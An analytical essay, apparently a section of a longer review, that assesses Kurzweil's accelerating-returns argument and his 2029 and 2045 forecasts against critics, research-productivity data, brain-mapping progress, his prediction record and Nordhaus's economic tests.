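Allen and Greaves begin by arguing that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion that past rates of progress can predict future ones, not a physical law. Such laws, they write, "will work until they don't". This doesn't show that the trend will stop, only that Kurzweil needs to give a reason to expect it to continue.

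Allen and Greaves then argue that faster hardware would run today's programs faster without making them smarter, so a singularity by 2045 also requires better programs. Kurzweil seems to accept the need for substantial progress in software, according to AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book.

Allen and Greaves's argument depends mostly on the next premise, that nobody can write such software without first understanding the foundations of human cognition. They hold that science is "just scraping the surface" of these foundations. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a reconstruction of the essay, distinguishes three ways to get the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves consider all three unlikely by 2045.

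Allen and Greaves argue that a map of the brain's parts would not be enough to duplicate it. As quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they write that to simulate flight, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient", because one also has to know how the parts work together. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain is like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a far more advanced machine.

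Allen and Greaves argued against the approach of building intelligence from scratch by pointing to the AI of 2011, which they found "narrow, rigid, and brittle". They saw no sign that the field was improving exponentially, and they thought the complexity brake applied to it too.

Allen and Greaves's last premise is the complexity brake, the claim that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They apply this to the brain in a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*. They write that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, while evolution has refined every neural circuit individually, and that closer study reveals more variation.

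Allen and Greaves also say that discoveries come irregularly, in unpredictable flashes between long periods of routine laboratory work. They conflate this with the complexity brake, in which each discovery takes more effort than the last. Irregular discoveries could still average out to a steady exponential, and the brake could operate even if discoveries came at regular intervals.

The essay does not measure how quickly knowledge of the brain has grown or how far it still has to go. AI Impacts makes this criticism and concludes that the disputed premises are open questions. Slow progress might still reach a distant goal by 2045, depending on the rate of progress and the distance remaining.

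The economist Arnold Kling thinks that the complexity brake also affects research on cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody had known was there. Both readers could be right, because a good theory makes old questions easier to answer and then raises new ones. Progress may therefore become much easier from time to time even if it gets harder over the long run.

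### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began by complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics who thought that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not answer the complexity brake argument.

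Kurzweil's first substantive answer, reproduced in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), draws an analogy with physical laws. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. Kurzweil argues that individual inventions are similarly unpredictable, while price-performance follows a smooth path.

This is a good reply to the remark that the law is not a physical law, because a regularity doesn't have to be fundamental to be reliable. But it doesn't show that the regularity is exponential, since a steady increase in the difficulty of research would also be a pattern emerging from thousands of unpredictable projects. The analogy with a gas is also loose. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of vast numbers of almost independent molecules, whereas chip makers are few, buy from the same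 suppliers and for years planned around a shared industry road map, which may partly explain their smooth progress.

Kurzweil's second answer, a familiar one from him, is that Allen confused a paradigm with the longer trend. As vacuum tubes neared their limit, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm". This answers the warning that such laws work until they don't, at least for computing up to now, but it bears on the complexity brake only indirectly. Greater research pressure means more people and money, so Kurzweil is saying that effort rises when progress gets difficult. Allen and Greaves could accept that, but would add that the next paradigm may take more effort to find than the last one did.

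His third answer, about the genome, does address the brake. Kurzweil says that if every circuit in the brain had its own design, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, and 100 trillion connections would take about 450 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil put it at 30 to 100 million after compression, which removes the repeated stretches. The genome is therefore too small to list every connection, so it must contain rules that build the same kinds of circuit many times, with variations.

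PZ Myers, who also criticised Kurzweil's choice of biological milestones, had attacked this argument a year earlier in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He wrote that neurons of one type share a general form but each is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify them. He argued that a brain made of identical modules would not work. Kurzweil partly allowed for this in 2011, saying that experience and learning add a great deal of information to the brain and that the same is true of AI systems.

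Myers and Kurzweil disagree less than the tone of their exchange implies. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both think nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, and that researchers would have to study the brain itself. The remaining question is whether a small genome means the brain's design is simple enough to work out in a few decades.

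The genome limits how much information the brain's initial design contains, which is a fair objection to the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually. But the complexity brake concerns the effort of understanding the brain, and even a short description can take a very long time to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. Working out the brain's design from the genome would also require knowing how cells use the genome during development, which is a large part of biology.

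Kurzweil ends by saying that he never proposed to copy a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use those principles in AI. Here he comes close to accepting the premise about birds. He then remarks that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". This was the strongest objection available to him, because it contradicts the premise that software has to wait for neuroscience, but he mentions it only in passing.

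The blogger who reproduced the exchange thought Allen's view was more realistic. He summarised Kurzweil's attitude as a belief that all future problems will be solved because past ones were, though he admitted that this might be unfair. The summary is unfair to Kurzweil's genome argument, which is specific to the brain, but it better describes his argument from successive paradigms.

### What a doubling costs

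Economists have measured something very like the complexity brake, though not in brain science. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

*growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers*.

They treat the growth rate as the output of research, so research productivity is the percentage improvement that each researcher contributes in a year. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant growth rate, which is simple exponential growth.

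Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling every two years is steady growth of 35% a year, continuously compounded, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and his colleagues divided semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not count as more effort. They found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate stayed constant, research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

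Their series runs from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over those 43 years, or 6.7% a year, so it doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled every two. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

These figures make it possible to state the brake precisely. If research productivity depends only on the density already reached and falls by the same percentage with every doubling, then *φ*, in the notation used earlier for Kurzweil's equations, is about 0.8, whereas his model requires exactly 1. The table shows how much chip density would have grown from 1971 to 2014 with and without the brake, and with and without more researchers.

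| | Researchers stay at the 1971 level | Researchers increase 18-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No brake | 3 million-fold | 10³⁸-fold |
| Brake as estimated | 1,100-fold | 3 million-fold |

Chip density actually increased about 3 million-fold. That figure appears in two opposite corners of the table, one with a brake and one without, so the density curve alone can't show whether there was a brake. The growth in the number of researchers shows that progress did not simply feed on itself without extra effort. Without a brake, 18 times as many researchers would have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. With the brake and no new researchers, density would still have kept growing, but by 2014 it would have taken nearly eight years to double.

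The 18-fold increase in researchers may overstate the brake, because chip companies also do research on power consumption, reliability and new products. If those tasks have taken a growing share of research budgets, the number of people working on density rose less than 18-fold. Measuring progress by price-performance instead of density makes less difference. Price-performance improved faster than density in some decades, but even if its growth rate had doubled since 1971, research productivity would still have fallen ninefold.

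The unit of progress matters more. Bloom and his colleagues measure progress in percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as much as going from a billion to two billion. Productivity measured in transistors added per researcher has risen more than a hundred thousandfold. Both units are valid, but Kurzweil's law is about doublings, so a fair test of it has to measure how much research each doubling takes. Nobody has either kind of unit for knowledge of the brain.

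Moore's law is not exceptional. Bloom and his colleagues also studied crop yields, medicine and individual firms, and write that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarizes their findings for the whole American economy. The study estimates that research effort there has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Each researcher's contribution to growth has halved about every 13 years.

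Other economists have found similar declines elsewhere. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up in which Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to China and Germany. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the study alongside evidence from other papers and accepts its main finding, with the qualifier "mostly".

### Whether the effort can keep growing

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues write that exponential growth results from large increases in research effort that offset declining research productivity. Allen and Greaves could cite the declining productivity as their brake, while Kurzweil could cite the rising effort, which his law already assumes.

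The evidence contradicts Kurzweil on one point. In his equations, growing resources make growth accelerate, but in the chip industry an 18-fold increase in researchers only kept the doubling time constant, because all the extra resources went into offsetting the complexity brake.

Allen and Greaves write that the complexity brake slows progress toward understanding the mind, and they contrast this with the "ever-accelerating advancement" that Kurzweil expects. But progress can continue for decades without slowing, even against a strong brake, if research effort grows quickly enough, as it did for chips. This counts against the strong form of the brake. The underlying disagreement is therefore about how long people will keep multiplying the effort, which neither side discussed directly in 2011.

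A single industry could keep adding researchers for quite a while. At the 1971–2014 pace, chip firms would need about eight times as many in 2045 as in 2014. That is a large increase, but many more countries now train engineers, and the industry could draw people from other fields.

Not all fields can do this at once. If research productivity in the whole economy keeps halving every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Suppose one worker in a hundred does research now, in 2026, and the workforce stays the same size. About 2.8 in a hundred would have to do research by 2045, and everyone would have to after 86 years. So the brake wouldn't necessarily end steady exponential growth before Kurzweil's date of 2045, though sustaining that growth would certainly require more researchers.

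Kurzweil also claims that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If a year of progress means a fixed percentage improvement, research effort would have to double every 13 years just to offset the brake and keep growth constant. To double the pace every decade as well, effort would have to double about every five and a half years. From 2000 to 2045 it would have to rise about 250-fold, compared with 11-fold for constant growth. Even the 250-fold figure is too low, because faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner.

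No plausible number of human scientists could sustain the acceleration. Kurzweil expects machines to do much of the thinking, and a population of artificial researchers could grow far faster than a human one. But his argument then depends on the machines arriving before human effort falls short. He can't use continued acceleration to predict the date of human-level AI if the acceleration itself requires human-level AI. Less capable AI could still help by letting each researcher do more, and how much it has helped so far has to be judged from measurements of AI progress.

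### The route through the brain

In 2001 Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the human brain the "most compelling" way to obtain the software of intelligence. He expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan the neurons around them in detail. Researchers would then extract the brain's methods and run them on faster hardware.

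With 2030 close, nobody has scanned a brain in this way. The best maps come from dead tissue that researchers cut into very thin slices, photograph with electron microscopes and reassemble by computer. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, covering about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, covering about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos.

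These achievements are remarkable but still far from a map of the human brain, which is more than a million times as large as the mouse sample. The rate of progress isn't encouraging for Kurzweil either. Biologists published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete human map would arrive around 2107. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and better microscopes and software could shorten the wait considerably. Still, the example shows that even exponential progress can miss 2045 by decades if it starts far enough from the goal.

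Research on the worm also supports the argument about birds. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years and still can't fully simulate its behaviour, because the diagram leaves out much of what each cell does and how chemical signals change it.

The mouse map came from MICrONS, a programme that the American government's intelligence research agency started in 2016 to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. Kurzweil had recommended almost exactly this approach. The institute Allen had founded was one of the main partners. By the time the consortium published the map nine years later, AI had changed completely for other reasons.

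The companies behind today's leading AI systems built them without first explaining human cognition. They train neural networks on enormous collections of text, images and computer code. Engineers write the learning procedure, and training then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the network predicts its data well. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Researchers now study the finished networks to find out how they work, and their understanding remains incomplete.

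The artificial neuron goes back to a simplified model of nerve cells from the 1940s, and studies of the visual cortex in cats influenced the layered networks that first recognised images well. Kurzweil could reasonably call these the biologically inspired methods he was looking for, but they came from fairly coarse knowledge of the brain that was decades old in 2011 and owe nothing to detailed scans.

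Allen and Greaves were thus right to doubt that brain science would deliver on Kurzweil's schedule, but wrong to think that much more capable software required a deep understanding of cognition. Some readers saw this mistake immediately. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right in principle, but he had the wrong method in mind, brain scanning. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter objected that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence.

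The same commenter discussed Allen's example that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that by the time a program could do that, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences easily, which refutes the idea that AI would remain "narrow, rigid, and brittle." It doesn't establish that human-level AI is near, because how easily people make an inference turned out to be a poor guide to what else a program that makes it can do.

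The success of training also does not remove the more general complexity brake. Developers have needed steeply rising amounts of computing, data and skilled labor to build better systems, much as chip makers needed more researchers to sustain Moore's law. They have not had to understand the brain, and they have so far been able to obtain the growing resources that training requires.

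## The 2045 date and Kurzweil's other forecasts

Kurzweil gets a date from a growth curve by choosing an amount of computing that he thinks would matter, measured in human brains, and finding the year in which the curve reaches it. The date is therefore only as reliable as his estimate of the brain's computing power, his growth curve and his view of what that much computing would do.

### From one brain to all brains

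In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons, that each neuron has 1,000 connections on average, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

*10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second*.

Ten billion human brains would together perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. According to Kurzweil's fitted formula for price-performance, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049. One cent would buy the same amounts in 2037 and 2059. Between 2023 and 2049, computing power per dollar would have to double every nine months on average.

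In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used a rounder estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, and he looked at the world's yearly production of computing instead of what one buyer gets for $1,000. AI Impacts reconstructs the argument with page references. Kurzweil forecast that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.

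Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expects a year's production of computing by then to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He thinks that merely matching human capacity would not change enough. In his forecast, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and a year's spending of a trillion dollars buys 10³⁵. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the same date and the same factor of a billion.

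AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never explains why the singularity should require a billion times human capacity. It suggests that the events of the early 2030s might already be disruptive enough, and that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound. By the book's own figures, computing would reach a thousand times human capacity in the later 2030s. The 2045 date therefore depends on which level Kurzweil counts as a singularity, as well as on the growth curve.

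The book's figures also imply a billionfold rise in about fourteen years, from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which requires a doubling every five or six months. Elsewhere Kurzweil describes much slower growth. In the 2005 questions and answers, he says information technologies double about every year, so a billionfold gain takes thirty years. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he shortens the thirty years to 25, saying that the growth is itself speeding up.

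Part of the discrepancy comes from the starting figure. Kurzweil writes in the book that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise it from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰. From there, computing would still have to double every eight or nine months, which is roughly the rate the 2001 formula gives for the late 2030s.

### The dates without the second exponential

The table shows when $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second under different assumptions about growth. Dates are rounded to the nearest year, so the formula's result of late 2023 appears as 2024.

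| Growth of price-performance | One brain for $1,000 | All brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted formula | 2024 | 2049 |
| Formula's level for 2000, then doubling every year | 2023 | 2056 |
| Formula's level and growth rate for 2000, held constant | 2028 | 2068 |
| Nvidia GB300 in 2025, then doubling every 1.7 years | 2035 | 2091 |

Without the second exponential, the date for one brain is only four years later, because that threshold is 23 doublings above the formula's level in 2000 and the growth rate has little time to rise. The date for all brains is nineteen years later. Someone who believes only in ordinary exponential growth can therefore accept Kurzweil's forecast for one brain almost unchanged, but has no reason to expect the threshold for all brains in the 2040s.

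The last row starts from an existing chip and uses the recent pace of improvement. At that pace, $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains near the end of the century. Higher spending would not close the gap, because even if the world spent a hundred times as much on computing as Kurzweil assumed, yearly production would reach his threshold only about eleven years sooner. Better algorithms could do more, but the date would then depend on a forecast about software, which his calculation for 2045 does not include.

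Kurzweil's 2024 book shows simple exponential growth, yet it keeps the 2045 date, which he derived from a steeper curve.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil bases his figure for the brain's computing capacity on an estimate of what its connections do, and other methods give different answers. In the 2005 book he cites Moravec's calculation from the retina. The retina detects about ten million edges and movements per second, and Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this processing, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. A similar extrapolation from a simulated piece of the cerebellum gives 10¹⁵.

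These estimates are for machines that do the same job as a piece of brain. Kurzweil thinks copying a particular person's brain neuron by neuron might require 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He considers his working figure of 10¹⁶ conservative for the easier task of matching the brain's function. That figure is reasonable, but scaling up by weight assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina, and nobody has tested this by building a whole brain.

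Kurzweil says the uncertainty hardly matters. By his estimate, if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity would come about eight years later. An error of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and an error of a billion by about 21. This is a standard reply in arguments about exponential growth, and it's correct but incomplete, because these delays assume the second exponential. The first factor of a thousand adds eight years, the next seven and the last six. If computing instead doubles every 1.7 years, each factor of a thousand adds 17 years.

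At that pace, the choice of estimate makes a large difference. Measured by the theoretical speed of its chips, $1,000 of AI hardware has already passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, but it would not reach 10¹⁹ until around 2050. Nothing obvious happened when hardware passed the lowest estimate, which suggests that the threshold was never very informative.

### From computing to intelligence

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, because the software matters too. In 2005 he expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain by about 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer. He thought researchers would have good models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

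Kurzweil based the 2029 forecast on his judgement about brain science, not directly on the computing curve. He had already predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010, and AI laboratories don't have to wait until equivalent hardware costs $1,000. He supported his judgement with the claim that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, but as AI Impacts points out, he never measured how much further the science had to go. The main weakness in his exchange with Allen and Greaves concerned whether software needed brain science at all.

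Kurzweil also assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to computing. He describes a billionfold increase in calculations per second as a billionfold increase in intelligence. But ten billion people thinking separately are not equivalent to one mind ten billion times as intelligent as a person. In chess, doubling a program's speed adds a modest number of rating points and does not make the program twice as good in any useful sense. Extra computing may help more with other tasks, and the benefit could differ greatly between, say, proving theorems and running clinical trials.

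Kurzweil answers that machines have advantages besides speed, since they share what they learn instantly, remember accurately and always work at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages over people does not give machines an overall advantage. The reply is logically fair, but today it seems less pressing than the lack of a measure of how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces.

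Kurzweil has also changed what he expects to happen in 2045. In the 2005 questions and answers, human-level AI is "just the precursor", and the singularity begins when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The billionfold figure there compares the machine intelligence created in a year with all human intelligence. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) instead quotes him as saying that people will multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the publisher's description of his 2024 book, the increase is a millionfold.

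A billion is a thousand times a million, or ten years of progress if computing doubles yearly, but the date has stayed the same. Merging also needs a working link between brains and computers, and we can't predict when that will exist from a curve of chip prices. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) expected that by 2029 the tiny robots meant to scan the brain would also provide this link.

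### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often cites his past forecasts as evidence for his method. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is especially useful for checking them, because it describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in some detail.

Kurzweil has scored his forecasts for 2009 himself. According to the science journalist John Rennie in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil told a blogger that year that the book contained 108 predictions. He judged 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. Later that year, he reviewed the predictions one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). People usually quote its score of 127 out of 147, or 86%. Luu's *Futurist predictions* reproduces a typical example from Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. In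 that passage, Diamandis calls the accuracy "stunning" without mentioning who did the scoring.

Rennie complains that Kurzweil interprets his own words very generously. Kurzweil had written that computer displays built into eyeglasses would project images into users' eyes. When challenged, he answered that such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. He also maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, although a 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the chip market by 2015.

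Even Kurzweil's clear successes may be less impressive than they look. His admirers often mention that in 1990 he predicted that the public would use computer networks for shopping, information and entertainment. Rennie points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals for such things through Minitel, a state-backed telephone service. Kurzweil's forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence for a special method if other people could have made it without one.

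Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. According to his notes on the method, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, and nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through another website, was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side.

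Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own predictions. He thought even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were fairly specific. Readers asked what chance would be, and nobody had a good answer. One volunteer reported marking as false a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, and as true the remark after it that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A failed forecast and a safe qualification together therefore scored 50%. The percentages depend heavily on how the assessor divides up the text.

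*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the study as one of its five cases. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 24% of the predictions true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, with more than half of all the predictions rated plainly false. Kurzweil had forecast convincing artificial touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images that a person could mistake for someone in the room. Every volunteer who judged these forecasts rejected them.

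Longer forecasts are harder for anyone, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that Kurzweil's growth curve is wrong. But most of his mistakes were predicting things too early. Assuming too high a growth rate would produce this error, and the error would grow the further ahead he looked.

Some of his misses bear on the law more directly because they concern rates. In 2001 he wrote that engineers were shrinking technology by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and that this shrinkage was also double-exponential. Even at a constant 5.6, the spacing between transistor gates on leading chips would have shrunk more than sixtyfold by 2025. It shrank about sixfold, from a little over 300 nanometres to about 50. In 2002 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but American life expectancy rose by about two years over the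 whole decade. The New Atlantis pointed to a passage in which he credits accelerating returns with "continued economic expansion" in 2009, when much of the world was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

Other forecasts did well. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and they reached that speed two or three years late. He also predicted that computers would read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century. That was a bold claim at the time, and the language models of 2020 came close to fulfilling it. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. This pattern fits poorly with his law, because the best data for it come from hardware.

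### 2029 and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 forecast for human-level AI since 1999, and he usually ties it to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, and the winnings go to charity.

Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the volunteers.

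Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a program and then say which was which. People took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character. A two-hour conversation with a judge looking for weaknesses is a much harder test. Kapor could still win, but his position looks far weaker than it did in 2002.

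Kurzweil has not changed his dates. In a 2024 Guardian interview, reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he stood by 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merging of brains with AI. In its description of the 2024 book, the publisher goes a little further and says that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is earlier than many researchers expect, but no longer eccentric. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the same point at 2060, so expert opinion has moved quickly toward Kurzweil's. The surveys' standard is much more demanding than Kurzweil's conversation test,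 so their dates are not directly comparable with his.

If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a good deal of credit. He named the year three decades in advance, when many specialists thought human-level AI was a century away or more. A pass would also vindicate his general advice to expect exponential growth in computing instead of extending the recent past in a straight line.

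The arrival of human-level AI in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, would be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories make it less likely, and ordinary exponential growth predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2028. Vinge reached a similar date without Kurzweil's curve, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's reasons for choosing 2029 have also proved wrong, since $1,000 still buys far less computing than he expected and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. AI developers instead got much of their computing by spending billions of dollars.

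Kurzweil could reply that his law concerns overall trends and that he never claimed to predict the route, which would be consistent with his comparison of technology to a gas. But if neither the price of computing nor the source of the software has to turn out as he said, it is hard to say what the law contributed to the forecast. Failure in 2029 would also be ambiguous, because he could blame slow software rather than the growth curve. The price of computing is a better test of that curve. By his formula, $1,000 will buy about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations per second by 2035. At the recent pace of AI chips, it would buy about 2 × 10¹⁶, ten thousand times less.

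## Economic output and AI capability as tests

Economic output and the measured abilities of AI systems test Kurzweil's larger claims more directly than computing power per dollar does, because those claims concern what people and machines achieve with computing power, which is only an input. The economic data go back much further than the AI data, which cover only a few years, but they respond more slowly to new technology.

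### What a rising growth rate looks like

One can look for double-exponential growth in any series by dividing it into consecutive, equal periods and comparing their percentage growth rates. The table shows three invented series that all start by growing 10% a year.

| Curve | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Exponential with one step up | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
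| Double-exponential | 10% | 15% | 23% | 34% |

The second and third series are identical until period 3, so a single speed-up could come from either a double exponential or a one-off change, such as a better method that everyone adopts at about the same time. Telling the two apart takes at least three periods, and more if the measurements are rough.

In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the growth rate takes 57 years to double, and no AI data series is long enough to show such a slow acceleration. Any acceleration visible within a few years must be far faster than the one he fitted, so it could support his general idea that growth rates rise, but not his formula.

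### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such an acceleration in the whole economy. He defines the "singularity" as a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. In his view, the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labor.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes the assumptions of a typical simulation, in which the amount of labor is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. With that elasticity, when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labor. Total spending on capital and capital's share of income therefore rise as capital gets cheaper.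 Growth accelerates because the improving input becomes more important, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

The standard equation for an economy of this kind is

*Y = [a·(A·K)^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *A* is how effective each unit of capital is, *L* is labor and *a* is a constant. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − *ρ*), so a value of 1.25 means that *ρ* is 0.2. As *A·K* grows, the labor term becomes negligible and output approaches a constant times *A·K*. If people invest a fixed share of output, capital then grows at a rate roughly proportional to *A*. Since *A* rises by 10% a year, the growth rate eventually does too, and output becomes double-exponential.

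Nordhaus's mechanism produces the curve that Kurzweil claims for computing at any elasticity above 1, whereas Kurzweil's own equations needed an exponent of exactly 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the economy settles into ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, output eventually levels off because the supply of labor is fixed.

Nordhaus derived six signs to look for in American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them:

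| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computers, its cost was falling only slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information makes up more and more of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
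| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of Nordhaus's six tests for an approaching singularity failed. Capital's share of income and information's share of the capital stock passed, but when he extrapolated their trends, both were about a century from the levels a singularity would require. The post concludes from this that a singularity won't happen before 2100.

The failed tests are good evidence that this kind of acceleration had not begun by the mid-2010s. The projected dates are much weaker evidence because they assume that a slow trend will not speed up, whereas in Nordhaus's own model faster growth of capital makes capital's share rise faster. His data also predate the AI systems that can now do a good deal of office work and programming.

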